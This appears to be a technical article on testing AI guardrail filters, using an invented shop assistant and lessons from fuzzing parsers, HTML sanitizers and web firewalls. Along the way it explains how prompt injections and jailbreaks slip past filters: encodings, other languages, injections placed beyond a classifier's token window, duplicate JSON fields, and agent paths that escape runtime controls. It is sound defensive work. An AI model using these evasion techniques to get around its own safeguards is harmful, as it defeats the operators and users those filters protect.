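# Testing AI Guardrail Filters with Fuzzing, Mutation Testing and Differential Testing

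## What guardrail filters do and why handwritten probes leave gaps

A guardrail filter sits outside a language model and allows, blocks or rewrites the model's inputs, outputs or proposed actions. Companies use these filters to stop forbidden content and attempts to hijack the model, both in chatbots and in agents, which are language models that can operate other software. Developers often check a filter with a short handwritten list of test inputs, called probes. Software engineers have more systematic methods for testing programs that face hostile input, including fuzzing, metamorphic testing, differential testing and mutation testing. All four can be adapted to guardrail filters.

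The filter works separately from whatever caution the model acquired in training. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of filters against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), write the condition for a successful attack as two things that must both hold. If P is the prompt, R the model's reply and G the attacker's harmful goal, the attack succeeds when

Assess(filter, P) = allow **and** Judge(R, G) = true.

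The model may still refuse a harmful prompt that gets past the filter. This helps protect the public but makes the filter harder to test, because someone who looks only at the final reply cannot tell whether the filter blocked the prompt or missed it and the model refused.

### Where filters sit

Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, lists four points where a filter can scan: the user's input, a tool call (the action and data that an agent proposes to send to another program), the tool's response, and the final output. Retrieved documents arrive with the user's input or in a tool's response. Some research filters instead use the model's internal states while it processes a prompt, but they usually need access that customers of a commercial model do not have.

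Forbidden content is whatever the operator's policy bars, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm. Prompt injection is text that tries to make the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. The user types a direct injection, while a third party plants an indirect one in an email, web page or document that the assistant reads while working for someone else. Microsoft scans for direct injections at the user input, and for indirect ones at both the user input and the tool response. An injection need not contain any forbidden content. Microsoft's example of an indirect injection is a planted line ordering a company blog post about a security breach, which contains nothing that a filter for hate or violence is meant to block.

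A filter covers only the points where someone has switched it on, and its settings can leave unexpected gaps. In an example from Microsoft, a model has a violence filter on its input and output, and an agent that uses the model has its own filter. The agent's settings completely replace the model's, so if they leave out tool calls and tool responses, nothing scans those for violence. OpenAI warns of similar gaps in its kit for building agents. When several agents hand work to one another, input checks run only for the first agent and output checks only for the agent that writes the final answer. Tool checks run only on the function tools a developer attached them to.

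### Three kinds of filter and two kinds of error

Pattern rules compare text with fixed keywords or with regular expressions, which describe character sequences such as "sixteen digits in groups of four". They are fast, and it is easy to see why a rule fired, but they miss attacks that do not match a known pattern.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to score each text, and the operator sets the score above which the filter blocks it. According to Wang and colleagues, classifiers generalise better than rules but need large training sets, and their accuracy can still fall on unfamiliar types of attack. The third kind is a language model acting as a judge. It receives the text, often with a written policy, and returns a verdict, sometimes after reasoning about what the user wants. Judges handle disguised intent best but use the most computing time. The last two kinds can overlap.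 *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a classifier that is itself a small language model trained to output a safety verdict.

Tool calls need a different kind of check. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that a general content classifier judges a command to delete every file by the surrounding text, without accounting for the deletion being irreversible. Operators therefore add a tool-call policy, which is a set of explicit rules about which actions the agent may take and with which arguments.

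Any of these filters can make two kinds of error. A miss lets a harmful input through, and over-blocking stops a benign one. Wang and colleagues measure misses as the share of attacks that pass the filter and over-blocking as the share of ordinary queries that it flags. An evaluation should report both rates, because a filter that blocks everything has no misses. On seven public benchmarks, the smaller *HaloGuard 1.0* model missed 9.5% of harmful prompts on average and blocked 4.3% of harmless ones. Lowering a classifier's threshold reduces misses but increases over-blocking.

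Safe and unsafe prompts are hardest to tell apart when they use the same words, as a nurse's and a poisoner's might. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports a test on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts with alarming words. The Jev filter stopped 181 of the unsafe prompts and 24 of the safe ones. The model behind it refused only three more of the safe prompts, so nearly all the over-blocking came from the filter.

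### Thirty probes for a shop assistant

Consider an online shop with a customer-service assistant, an invented example that will recur. The assistant answers questions, looks up help articles and orders, and can issue refunds. It has three filters:

- A pattern filter blocks card numbers in outgoing replies and a list of stock injection phrases in incoming text.
- A classifier scores customers' messages and retrieved articles from 0 to 1, and blocks anything at 0.8 or above.
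- A tool-call policy allows refunds of up to $100 and sends larger ones to a member of staff.

Before launch, a developer writes thirty probes. Ten are injections typed into the chat, and four are injections in the first paragraph of a help article. Six ask for forbidden content, six are ordinary customer questions, and four are refund calls for $5,000. The filters handle all thirty correctly.

The shop needs correct decisions on far more inputs than that. Its intended input space, which is all the harmful and benign inputs the filters should handle, varies in at least three ways.

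| | What can arrive | What the 26 text probes contain |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English, French, German, Polish, Turkish, Vietnamese | English |
| Encoding | plain text, base64, URL encoding, lookalike letters, invisible characters | plain text |
| Position | chat message, opening of an article, deep in a long article, order record | chat message, opening of an article |

Six languages, five encodings and four positions make 120 combinations, and the probes cover only two of them. The classifier could allow every harmful message in Turkish and still score thirty out of thirty. If the same person writes the rules and the probes, any case they overlooked in the rules is likely to be missing from the probes too.

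All three gaps are plausible. On language, Microsoft's *Foundry Safety* material says that the company trained and tested its content filter in eight languages, that quality may vary in others, and that customers should run their own tests. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark built around African languages, found that every family of guardrail model it tested scored highest in English, and calls English-centred results a "deceptive ceiling". However, *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older multilingual attack test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026, and found that the gap between widely used and less-used languages had largely closed for frontier models. That test measured the models' own replies. A separate filter is often a much smaller model with its own training data, so the shop cannot assume that it improved at the same pace.

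Language can also cause over-blocking. If the harmful training examples include many translations and the harmless ones few, a classifier may learn to treat a foreign script as a sign of harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* therefore includes each of its 46 languages in both the harmful and the harmless examples. The shop's six benign probes, all in English, would not reveal a filter that blocks polite customers writing in Vietnamese.

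Encoding affects the pattern filter most. Base64 rewrites any text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, so a rule that matches a phrase will miss it, while a capable model may well decode it. Microsoft lists encoding among the attacks that its own injection filter should recognise.

The easiest gap to overlook is where the injection sits in the text. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a classifier for injections and jailbreaks, takes in 512 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) at a time. Meta recommends splitting longer text into segments and scanning them all. Suppose the shop's developer uses a classifier with the same limit but forgets to split the text, so the software drops everything after token 512. All four article probes still pass, because their injections are in the first paragraph.

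The refund probes have a similar weakness, since all four go through the refund tool, where the policy is applied. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can affect the outside world, and compare them with eight arrangements of runtime controls. Five of the paths bypass every arrangement except the one that watches from the kernel, the core of the operating system. These five include a background process that keeps running after the tool call that started it has returned, and a job that the agent schedules for later. Toyoda and colleagues tested only four of the 15 paths and inferred the results for the rest from the designs, so the count of five is partly a prediction. A simple assistant may have only a few of these paths, but the shop's developer still needs to find out which ones, and probing only the refund tool won't show that.

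### Four ways to test more than a person can write

Fuzzing means testing with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. A fuzzer starts from an existing input, called a seed, and makes variants of it by translating, re-encoding, padding or rewording. It often uses feedback from earlier inputs to choose the next ones. With the shop's classifier, the feedback could be the score. If a variant lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.90, the fuzzer keeps that variant and changes it again. Attackers already work this way. The survey by Wang and colleagues includes LLM-Fuzzer, a tool that produces jailbreaks by altering templates that people wrote.

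Metamorphic testing relies on rules, called metamorphic relations, about how a known change to the input should affect the output. For example, a harmful request should stay blocked after translation into Polish, and a harmless question about a late parcel should stay allowed. A relation can also require the verdict to flip. The *HaloGuard 1.0* training data pairs harmful prompts with benign ones that keep the topic and vocabulary and change only the intent. A tester could use similar pairs to check that the filter separates them.

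In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to two or more systems that should agree and examines every disagreement. When the shop upgrades its classifier, it can run last month's messages through the old and new versions and read only those they classify differently. A disagreement alone does not show which version is wrong, and the comparison misses any message that both versions misclassify in the same way.

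Mutation testing checks how well the probes test the filter. The tester makes copies of the filter, called mutants, each deliberately broken in one small way, and runs the probes on them. A mutant is killed if any probe fails and survives if they all pass. If the tester raises the shop's refund limit from $100 to $1,000, the mutant survives, because the four refund probes each ask for $5,000 and the policy still sends them to staff. A probe for $101 would kill it. A mutant without the card-number rule also survives, because none of the thirty probes produces a reply containing a card number.

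The word "mutation" means different things in fuzzing and mutation testing. In fuzzing, an input mutation changes a probe to find inputs that the filter gets wrong. Mutation testing changes the filter and runs the same probes against it, to find faults that the probes would not catch.

### The oracle problem

Generating a million inputs is easy, but a person or program must then decide whether the filter handled each one correctly. Testers call whatever makes that decision the oracle. When fuzzing conventional software, they can often use crashes as the oracle, because a crash is a failure whatever the program is for. A guardrail filter that wrongly allows a message returns "allow" without crashing, just as it does for the thousands of messages it should allow, so the mistake looks the same in the log as a correct decision.

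With thirty probes, the developer acts as the oracle by writing down each right answer in advance. This is impractical for a million probes, so testers automate the judgement, which introduces new errors. The Jev experiments used a keyword-based detector to count refusals. In the run without the filter, it recorded three refusals of safe prompts, but inspection showed that the model had given a harmless answer to one of them, a question about pineapples joining political parties.

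Human labels can also be wrong. After a review of its model's remaining failures, *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes most of the apparent misses to prompts that the benchmarks had mislabelled as harmful. The developers have an interest in that conclusion, but if it is correct, other filters' published miss rates on the same benchmarks also partly reflect bad labels.

Metamorphic and differential testing ease the problem by checking whether two verdicts match, which a script can do even when nobody has labelled either input. But the script cannot verify that a translation kept the harmful meaning, so some of the mismatches it reports will be false alarms.

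### Why it matters now

Filter test results now affect when an AI company releases a product. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on slowing the development of the most capable AI models. Amodei (2026) argues that whether someone can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and on how they test them. He also discloses that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which he says were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

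A company that ties a release to such a standard needs to know when its filters have met it, and a test set with the same blind spots as the shop's thirty probes would pass them too early. Tests also need to check that the filters are switched on, as well as how accurate they are. In August 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) described an earlier lapse at the same company, in which 133 million exchanges with contractors ran without the bioweapon classifiers over 11 months. A single probe that the classifiers should have blocked, sent through the contractors' channel, could have revealed the lapse, whereas measuring how well the classifiers tell harmful text from harmless would not have.

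## What fuzzing and differential testing have found in parsers, sanitizers and firewalls

Programmers faced the same problem as the shop with its thirty probes long before anyone put a filter in front of a language model. A parser turns incoming text or bytes into a structure the rest of the program can use. It has to handle any input a stranger sends, and its author can think of only some of those inputs. Fuzzing has found tens of thousands of bugs in such code since the late 1980s. It has also missed serious bugs for years, usually for reasons that apply to guardrails too.

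### The fuzzing loop

A modern fuzzer repeats five steps, often hundreds or thousands of times a second:

1. Pick an input from a stored collection. At the start this holds only the seeds, for example a few ordinary ZIP files.
2. Change a copy of it, by flipping bits, deleting or repeating a stretch of bytes, or splicing in part of another input.
3. Run the program under test on the changed copy.
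4. Observe whether the program crashed or hung, and which parts of its code ran.
5. Save any input that caused a crash for a person to examine. If an input reached code that no earlier input had reached, add it to the collection so that later rounds can build on it. Discard the rest.

By keeping inputs that reach new code, the fuzzer can get past a difficult check one part at a time. Suppose a program reads a file only if it begins with a particular four-byte signature, which it checks byte by byte. Random bytes have one chance in 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, of passing. But when the first byte is right, the program goes on to the second comparison, which is new code, so the fuzzer keeps that input and makes further changes to it. If it always changed the next byte that had to match, it would need about 256 tries for each, or roughly 1,000 in all. A real fuzzer also has to find which byte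 to change, which takes more tries, but still far fewer than billions.

Most fuzzers measure progress in edges. An edge is a move from one basic block, a run of instructions with no branch inside it, to another. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* explains that common fuzzers keep a map of edges and mark the ones each input uses.

This method is called coverage-guided fuzzing, and the tool American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) made it popular in the 2010s. Purely random generation is older and simpler, and needs no seeds or knowledge of the program, but its inputs rarely get past a check like the signature above. Grammar-based generation builds inputs from written rules of the format, such as the rule that a web request consists of a request line, some headers, an empty line and a body. Nearly every input then gets past the early checks and tests the code behind them. However,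 someone has to write the grammar, and the fuzzer will not try anything the grammar leaves out unless it also makes changes that break the rules. These methods combine well, and *dippy gram* (Kallus, Smith and Utley, 2023) used both a grammar and coverage feedback to test programs that parse web addresses.

### From random characters to OSS-Fuzz

Random characters were enough to break a good deal of software in the 1980s. One night an operating-systems researcher was working over a dial-up line in the rain, and the stray characters that the noisy line added kept crashing ordinary programs. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, turned this into an experiment. They wrote a program named fuzz that produced streams of up to 100,000 random characters, and fed its output to 88 standard utilities on seven versions of Unix. On six of the versions,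 between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities they tried crashed or hung. (On the seventh they tried only one utility.)

Miller and his co-authors counted a run as a failure only if the program crashed or hung. They did not check whether the output was correct, which made the test easy enough to run on every program but allowed programs that returned nonsense to pass.

The same crude test still finds bugs. Miller, Koski and colleagues repeated it in 1995 in *Fuzz Revisited*. Every system they could compare had improved, but failure rates remained significant. A later rerun, *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, found crashes or hangs in 9 of 74 utilities on Linux, 12 of 76 on macOS and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD.

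Google started OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to fuzz open-source projects continuously for free. A project's developers write fuzz targets, which are short programs that pass the fuzzer's bytes to the code under test. Google's machines build the project, run the fuzzers and file a report for each bug, including the range of code changes in which it first appeared. Five months after the launch, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that the service was running 10 trillion test inputs a day on 47 projects and had found more than 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential security vulnerabilities. By May 2025, according to Google, it had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs.

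*Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry et al., 2026) counted 1,311 projects in OSS-Fuzz in September 2025. In the projects it analysed, the median rate was roughly one bug for every fifty builds. At that rate, a single day's fuzzing finds few bugs, and much of the benefit comes from repetition. The paper cites an earlier analysis that traced about 77% of some 23,000 OSS-Fuzz bugs to recent code changes, so a project that had no bugs last month may have some now.

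### Code that the fuzzer never reached

Even after a long period of fuzzing, much of a program may never have run. Shirai and colleagues left out 748 of the 1,311 projects because each had fewer than ten recorded bugs. Some had only recently joined. For the others, they reasoned that when continuous fuzzing finds almost nothing over a long period, the cause is more likely a faulty set-up or shallow fuzz targets than an absence of bugs.

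The best-documented example is libarchive, a library that unpacks RAR, 7z and many other archive formats. Windows 11 has used its own version since October 2023, and OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing the original continuously since at least 2016. In January 2024 Microsoft patched two flaws in the RAR code that could let a malicious archive run an attacker's program. Terrynini (2025), in *From Convenience to Contagion*, tried to reproduce them by running AFL++, a successor to AFL, with existing RAR archives as seeds, and one of the two flaws caused its first crash after 56 seconds.

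OSS-Fuzz had missed something so easy to find because its inputs ran little of libarchive's code. According to its own statistics, in June 2024 they ran only 15.03% of that code, and 4.07% of the file that reads RAR archives. The cause was a checksum, a short number stored in an archive so that software can detect damage. A fuzzer that changes an archive's contents almost never changes the checksum to match, so libarchive rejected the altered files before the deeper code could run. The project's maintainers had foreseen this, and their fuzzing set-up switched on an option to continue after a wrong checksum, but nobody had defined that option in the build files, so it had no effect. After they fixed the mistake, coverage rose to 63.10%.

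The 56 seconds make the flaw seem somewhat easier to find than it was, because Terrynini knew which RAR feature contained it and looked for archives that used that feature. The faulty functions were also only about three years old, so OSS-Fuzz had not been missing the flaw since 2016. Even so, people overlooked the clear warning in the published coverage figure for a long time.

GitHub reports that in December 2024 one of its security researchers found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, which plays audio and video on many Linux systems. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had been fuzzing GStreamer for seven years, but with only two active fuzzers and about 19% coverage. The encryption library OpenSSL had 139 fuzzers. The researcher suggests that developers may stop checking a project after enrolling it because they feel that Google is protecting it. Some enrolled projects failed to build, so OSS-Fuzz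 was not testing them.

The Hacker News (2024) reported that fuzz targets written by a language model had exposed an OpenSSL flaw that was probably two decades old, and that Google said the existing human-written targets could not have found it. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* describes another OpenSSL bug, 25 years old and of low severity, that the team found in a 2026 campaign when it repaired broken fuzz targets.

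High coverage does not rule out bugs either, because a line of code can be correct for most values and wrong for one. GitHub describes a web-server function that divides by zero when one field equals 4,312. A fuzzer ran the function 1,910 times without triggering the error. By reading the code, Terrynini found another RAR flaw, which appears only when a block of data has exactly the length declared elsewhere in the archive. Fuzzers can miss this flaw because they often shorten inputs when the shorter version seems to reach the same code, and shortening can break the length match.

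Someone judging a guardrail's test report should therefore check which components the probes reached, as well as how many probes were sent. If the shop's chat page rejected any message containing invisible characters, a million such messages sent through the page would test only the page, because none would reach the classifier behind it.

### Bugs that do not crash

The failures that matter most in a filter often don't cause crashes. Terrynini came across one in libarchive, which scores an archive against each format it knows and chooses the format with the highest score. RAR can score at most 30, while ZIP can score 32, and libarchive looks for ZIP's signature anywhere in the file. So if a lightly compressed RAR archive has a ZIP file inside it, libarchive may open the whole thing as a ZIP and show only the inner file's contents. A program that reads the same archive as RAR will list different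 files, and neither program will crash.

A parsing discrepancy occurs when two programs read the same input differently. It becomes a security problem when one program is a filter and the other is the program it protects.

Differential fuzzing looks for such cases by running differential tests on generated inputs. Earlier coverage-guided tools compared only exit codes, the numbers that programs return to show whether they succeeded. Kallus and Smith (2023), in *dippy_gram*, also compared the programs' output, which can reveal when two parsers accept the same web address but extract different parts from it.

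Fuzzers also find more discrepancies, or inputs that programs handle differently, when they are guided by differences in the programs' behavior rather than by one program's coverage. *NEZHA* (Petsios, Tang and colleagues, 2017) used this approach to test PDF viewers, encryption libraries and parsers for two other file formats, and found 778 previously unknown discrepancies. Per input tested, it found six times as many discrepancies as general-purpose fuzzers such as AFL that were guided by a single program.

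### Fifty readings of a ZIP file

ZIP is a good subject for this kind of test because many programs read it. Office documents, Android apps and Java packages are all ZIP files with different file extensions. The format also leaves room for programs to interpret the same archive differently. For example, it records each file's name twice, once just before the file's data and once in a directory at the end of the archive, and the two records may not match.

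*My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares 50 ZIP parsers written in 19 languages. Its fuzzer, *ZipDiff*, mutates archives in ways specific to the ZIP format, runs all 50 parsers on each resulting archive and compares the files they extract. The parsers run in parallel in separate containers, so a strange archive cannot damage the test machine. The team recommends at least 128 GB of memory for a full run.

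The researchers sorted the disagreements into 14 types of ambiguity, ten of them new, and built sample archives for each type. Fifty parsers make 1,225 pairs, and You and colleagues found that 1,221 of those pairs disagreed on at least one type. An attacker who knows which two parsers a system uses can therefore almost certainly build a file that they read differently. The figure doesn't indicate how often parsers disagree on ordinary files, because the archives were designed around known ambiguities.

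You et al. demonstrated five ways to exploit this. One gets a file past an email gateway, which scans attachments for malware before delivery. If the gateway and the recipient open an archive with different parsers, the gateway may scan a harmless file while the recipient opens a different one. Another alters a signed Java package in a way that still passes the signature check in Spring Boot, a widely used web framework. Gmail and two other email providers paid the researchers bounties for their reports.

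The team did not have to decide which parser was right, because a disagreement between the email gateway and the recipient's program is a fault even if the gateway follows the specification and the program does not.

### Sanitizers that let code through and cut harmless content

An HTML sanitizer takes formatted text from a user, such as a comment on a website, and removes anything that could run code in other visitors' browsers. It parses the text into a tree of elements, deletes the dangerous ones and writes the tree out again as text. The visitor's browser then parses that text again. If the browser builds a different tree from the sanitizer's, something that the sanitizer treated as plain text may run as code.

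Klein and Johns (2024), in *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time*, tested 11 sanitizers in five programming languages. They started with three very simple attacks that any sanitizer should recognise, then wrapped each one in up to 25 layers of awkward but mostly harmless HTML, using 47 tags chosen for their complicated parsing rules. This produced 12 million different fragments. They ran each fragment through every sanitizer and loaded any output that still contained the attack in Chromium, Firefox and WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari. The attack only called a reporting function, so they could confirm that the code had run without checking each case by eye.

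Klein and Johns bypassed nine of the 11 sanitizers. Six failed with their default settings, and three more failed only when the researchers allowed extra tags. Websites commonly loosen the defaults, and the researchers say most of the bypasses needed only one or two extra tags. They did not bypass the other two, sanitize-html and loofah, but they could test loofah only with its default tags because it has no option to allow more.

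A sanitizer can also err in the other direction. All 11 had parsing faults that led them to remove or mangle harmless content, which corresponds to over-blocking in a guardrail. To measure how well each one read HTML, Klein and Johns compared its tree with the browser's. The outermost parts of such a tree, such as images and pieces of text, are its leaves. If a and b are the numbers of leaves in the two trees, and s is the number that appear at the same place in both, then

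similarity = s / (a + b − s).

If the browser's tree has four leaves, the sanitizer's has three, and two leaves match, the similarity is 2 / (4 + 3 − 2) = 0.4. Identical trees score 1. Compared with Chromium, the sanitizers scored from 0.15 to 0.94. The test fragments were deliberately difficult, so scores for an ordinary blog comment would presumably be much higher.

Loofah and sanitize-html, the two sanitizers that stopped every attack, scored 0.22 and 0.39 for how accurately they read HTML. The most accurate sanitizer, a Ruby library named rgrove/sanitize, scored 0.94 but let attacks through in its looser configuration. According to Klein and Johns, loofah and sanitize-html differed because, when writing out the result, they consistently converted the special characters in text to a form that a browser displays without running. This made up for their poor reading of the input, but they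 still damaged harmless content. For instance, sanitize-html deletes everything inside one kind of text box, harmless or not.

Two other results matter for any filter that rewrites text. First, 19,843 of the fragments ran code in a browser only after a sanitizer had processed them. Some sanitizers created attacks by decoding text that had been harmless while encoded. Second, browsers handled the same fragments differently. When the researchers inserted fragments into an existing page, Chromium ran the code in 668,897 of them and Firefox in 497,941, because Firefox departs from the official HTML rules in places. Firefox also ran some code that Chromium treated as plain text, so a sanitizer that followed the rules perfectly would still have left Firefox users open to attack.

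### Firewalls that lose sight of a known attack

A web application firewall reads requests on their way to a website and blocks those that look like attacks. It is probably the conventional software most similar to a guardrail filter. Researchers have mostly tried to evade these firewalls by disguising the attack, for example with an unusual encoding. *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) left the attack undisguised and changed only the parts of the request around it.

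The study began with simple attack payloads that the standard rules of every firewall tested were already confirmed to block. A grammar-based fuzzer then placed a payload inside a valid web request and altered everything else, such as the headers, separators and field names. Because the payload never changed, a firewall that let the request through must have failed to find the payload or to parse the part that contained it, rather than failed to recognise it as an attack.

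One of their examples uses a multipart form, a request that carries several fields and declares in a header the marker that separates them. The altered request declares its marker in two conflicting ways. The firewall uses the first declaration it recognizes and finds a single harmless field. The web framework behind it, the software that turns requests into data for the website's own code, follows a little-used rule for assembling a marker from pieces, so it gets a different marker and finds the field containing the attack.

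The team placed tiny web applications behind the firewalls, and each application used a popular framework to parse the requests it received. A script searched the parsed fields for the original payload, so a request counted as a bypass only if the firewall allowed it and the framework recovered the payload. The condition for a successful jailbreak in the survey by Wang and colleagues has the same form. The second requirement matters because most firewalls let through malformed requests that they cannot parse, and the frameworks usually reject those requests. Akhavani and colleagues estimate that counting everything that got through could have wrongly labelled more than half of the altered requests as bypasses.

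A request changed in several ways might have succeeded because of only one change. The team therefore reduced each successful request to the fewest changes that still worked and removed duplicates. This left 1,207 unique bypasses from 373,670 requests. The team grouped the bypasses into 24 classes by the kind of change.

| Format of the request body | Firewalls that could inspect it | Unique bypasses | Classes |
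|---|---|---|---|
| Multipart form | all five | 351 | 12 |
| XML | Cloudflare, ModSecurity | 299 | 7 |
| JSON | all five | 557 | 5 |

According to the paper's abstract, the 1,207 bypasses were spread across five firewalls: those of Amazon (AWS), Microsoft (Azure), Google (Cloud Armor) and Cloudflare, and the open-source ModSecurity. But the detailed results and the discussion both report that AWS was not bypassed, so all the bypasses came from the other four. The paper also counts six frameworks in its description of the experiment but seven in its results, which list Node.js's built-in web server separately. Dividing 1,207 by 373,670 would not give a failure rate, because the team had removed duplicates and counted each combination of firewall and framework separately.

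The number of bypass classes is more useful to a defender than the number of individual bypasses, because one parser fix may close a whole class, while blocking individual requests would still let similar ones through.

The experiment used the firewalls' default settings as of mid-2024, and Microsoft has since said that it is retiring the rules that the team tested. The script confirmed that the payload arrived intact, but whether it would do any damage depends on what a real website does with the field. To see how widely the method might apply, the researchers checked password-reset pages on 100 popular websites. They excluded about half, and more than 90% of the rest accepted a multipart form in place of the usual format, so an attacker could often choose whichever format allows the bypass. The researchers sent no attacks to these sites, so the figure does not show how many were vulnerable.

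### Rewriting the input before anyone reads it

Akhavani and colleagues also built a defence, a normalising proxy that sits in front of the firewall. It parses each request with a strict parser generated from the official grammar and rejects any it cannot parse. It rewrites the rest as clean new requests, keeping only the necessary parts. The firewall and the website both receive the rewritten version, which leaves much less room for their parsers to interpret it differently.

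The team tried the proxy on 63 of the bypasses. It rejected 55 and rewrote the other eight, all of which Cloudflare's firewall then blocked. The proxy also accepted every valid form in a collection taken from three other projects' test suites, which is some evidence that it does not over-block.

However, this test does not support the abstract's claim that the proxy handles every bypass in the study, because the proxy covers only multipart forms and 856 of the 1,207 bypasses used XML or JSON. The researchers also decided that they did not need to fuzz the proxy itself, partly because the firewall behind it would stop anything that slipped through. That argument is weak because the proxy adds another parser to the chain, and every parser in the ZIP and HTML studies read some input differently from the others. AWS's clean result is better evidence that strict parsing can work at scale, although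 it comes from only a few hours of fuzzing.

### What carries over to guardrails

A guardrail filter must read its input the same way as whatever consumes that input, whether that is a language model, a payment system or a customer's browser. The shop's classifier doesn't, because of its 512-token limit. It misses an injection near the end of a long help article, just as the firewall missed a payload in a form field it never found.

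The design of the firewall study would suit the shop's refund tool with few changes. Suppose the assistant sends refund requests as JSON, and one request contains the amount twice, first as $50 and then as $5,000. If the policy's parser keeps the first value and the payment system's parser keeps the last, the policy approves $50 and the shop pays out $5,000. JSON's rules are loose enough to allow such disagreements, which is why Möller, Weißberg and colleagues built a tool to look for them (*Cross-Language Differential Testing of JSON Parsers*, 2024). The shop's developer could keep the $5,000 refund fixed, vary the rest of the request and have a test copy of the payment system record what it would have paid. Any request that the policy allowed and the test copy recorded as $5,000 is a miss. The four handwritten refund probes would not reveal this problem, because they all state the amount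 in the ordinary way.

Like the normalising proxy, a shop that decodes base64 or removes invisible characters before filtering should pass the cleaned text to the model, so that the filter and the model receive the same text. The sanitizer results also suggest running the pattern filter after any characters are removed, because removing them can join up a forbidden phrase. A company that puts one filter in front of several models faces a similar problem to the sanitizers that had to serve both Chromium and Firefox, since one model may decode an encoding that another ignores.

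Other parts of the method depend on things a guardrail lacks. ZIP, HTML and web requests have written specifications, which may be vague in places but let a program determine what most inputs mean. In the firewall study, a script could confirm success by finding an exact string in a field. No grammar determines whether a customer's message is a threat or a joke, or whether a harmful request still means the same thing after someone rewords it in Turkish. A tester who keeps an injection word for word and varies what surrounds it can tell from a log that it reached the model, but not how the model interpreted it. Attackers also have no reason to keep the wording fixed.

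Code coverage gives a fuzzer little guidance when the filter is a learned classifier. A parser takes different branches for different inputs, so the fuzzer can keep the inputs that reach new branches. A typical neural network does much the same arithmetic on every message, with the same stored numbers in the same order, so its code coverage after one harmless question is almost the same as after a million attacks. The fuzzer needs some other signal, such as the classifier's score, to decide which inputs to keep.

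## Writing down the inputs the filter is meant to handle

A tester can find which inputs a classifier's tests have missed by measuring coverage of the inputs themselves, which code coverage cannot show. To do this, the tester writes down the inputs the filter should handle and divides them into groups whose members it should treat the same way. Software testers call this partitioning the input space. Each group, or cell, needs at least one test.

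Testers can first divide the inputs using the operator's policy, which states what the filter should block. They can then divide them by how the same content can arrive, such as its language, its encoding and its place in a document.

### From a policy to rules and examples

Most policies are too broad to test as they stand. If the shop forbids "abusive content", the rule covers threats, slurs and sexual remarks, and a filter can be good at catching one of these and poor at catching another. The tester has to split the policy into rules narrow enough that two people would usually agree on whether a message breaks them.

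Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale to build *POLY-GUARD*, a benchmark for filters. A software agent collected more than 150 policies in eight domains, including finance, law and social media. A language model extracted over 1,000 rules from them and grouped the rules into more than 400 categories. For each rule, another model wrote examples that break it, and a further step turned these into safe examples on the same topic.

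The team ran 19 filters on the result and scored them with F1, which combines precision (the share of blocked examples that were really harmful) with recall (the share of harmful examples that the filter blocked):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The filters averaged 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity, both categories taken from Instagram's policy. Meta's LlamaGuard 4 caught 75.9% of the harmful cybersecurity examples but only 3.8% of those based on the EU's AI Act. Meta may never have meant it to enforce that law, so the low figure does not prove that the filter is faulty. But a company that has to comply with the law would need to know that the filter missed most of these examples.

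A new version can also get worse in one category while improving overall. LlamaGuard's average F1 on the Instagram categories rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth, but its score for hate speech fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth. An operator who looked only at the average would miss that drop.

Kang and colleagues took most of their policies from Western institutions and global platforms, and acknowledge that this leaves out harms specific to other regions. *UbuntuGuard* instead started from hostile queries written by experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers and lawyers, and had a language model write five to eight rules for each query. This can cover harms that no published policy mentions.

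### Separate cells for harmless look-alikes

Harmless messages that use a forbidden category's vocabulary need their own cells, because a filter can block nearly all of them and still have good overall accuracy.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, an early test suite based on this idea, for filters that detect hate speech. They drew up 59 candidate behaviours from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. They kept 29, of which 18 are kinds of hate and 11 are harmless. They left out anything that depends on earlier messages, and anything on which people disagree, such as jokes.

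Each harmless case is a small edit of a hateful one, such as replacing "hate" with "love". Most cases come from templates with a blank for the group, so the same sentence tests the filter on women, Muslims, disabled people and four other groups. Five annotators labelled every case. The team then discarded the ambiguous cases and others from the same templates, which left 3,728.

The table gives the percentage of cases that two commercial filters classified correctly. Perspective is Google's service for rating comments, and SiftNinja came from the moderation company Two Hat.

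| Kind of text | Correct verdict | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | block | 100.0 | 4.5 |
| Slurs used as insults | block | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group they target | allow | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Hateful statements negated ("no one in this group deserves to die") | allow | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Posts that quote hate in order to condemn it | allow | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| All hateful cases | block | 89.5 | 9.0 |
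| All harmless cases | allow | 48.2 | 86.6 |

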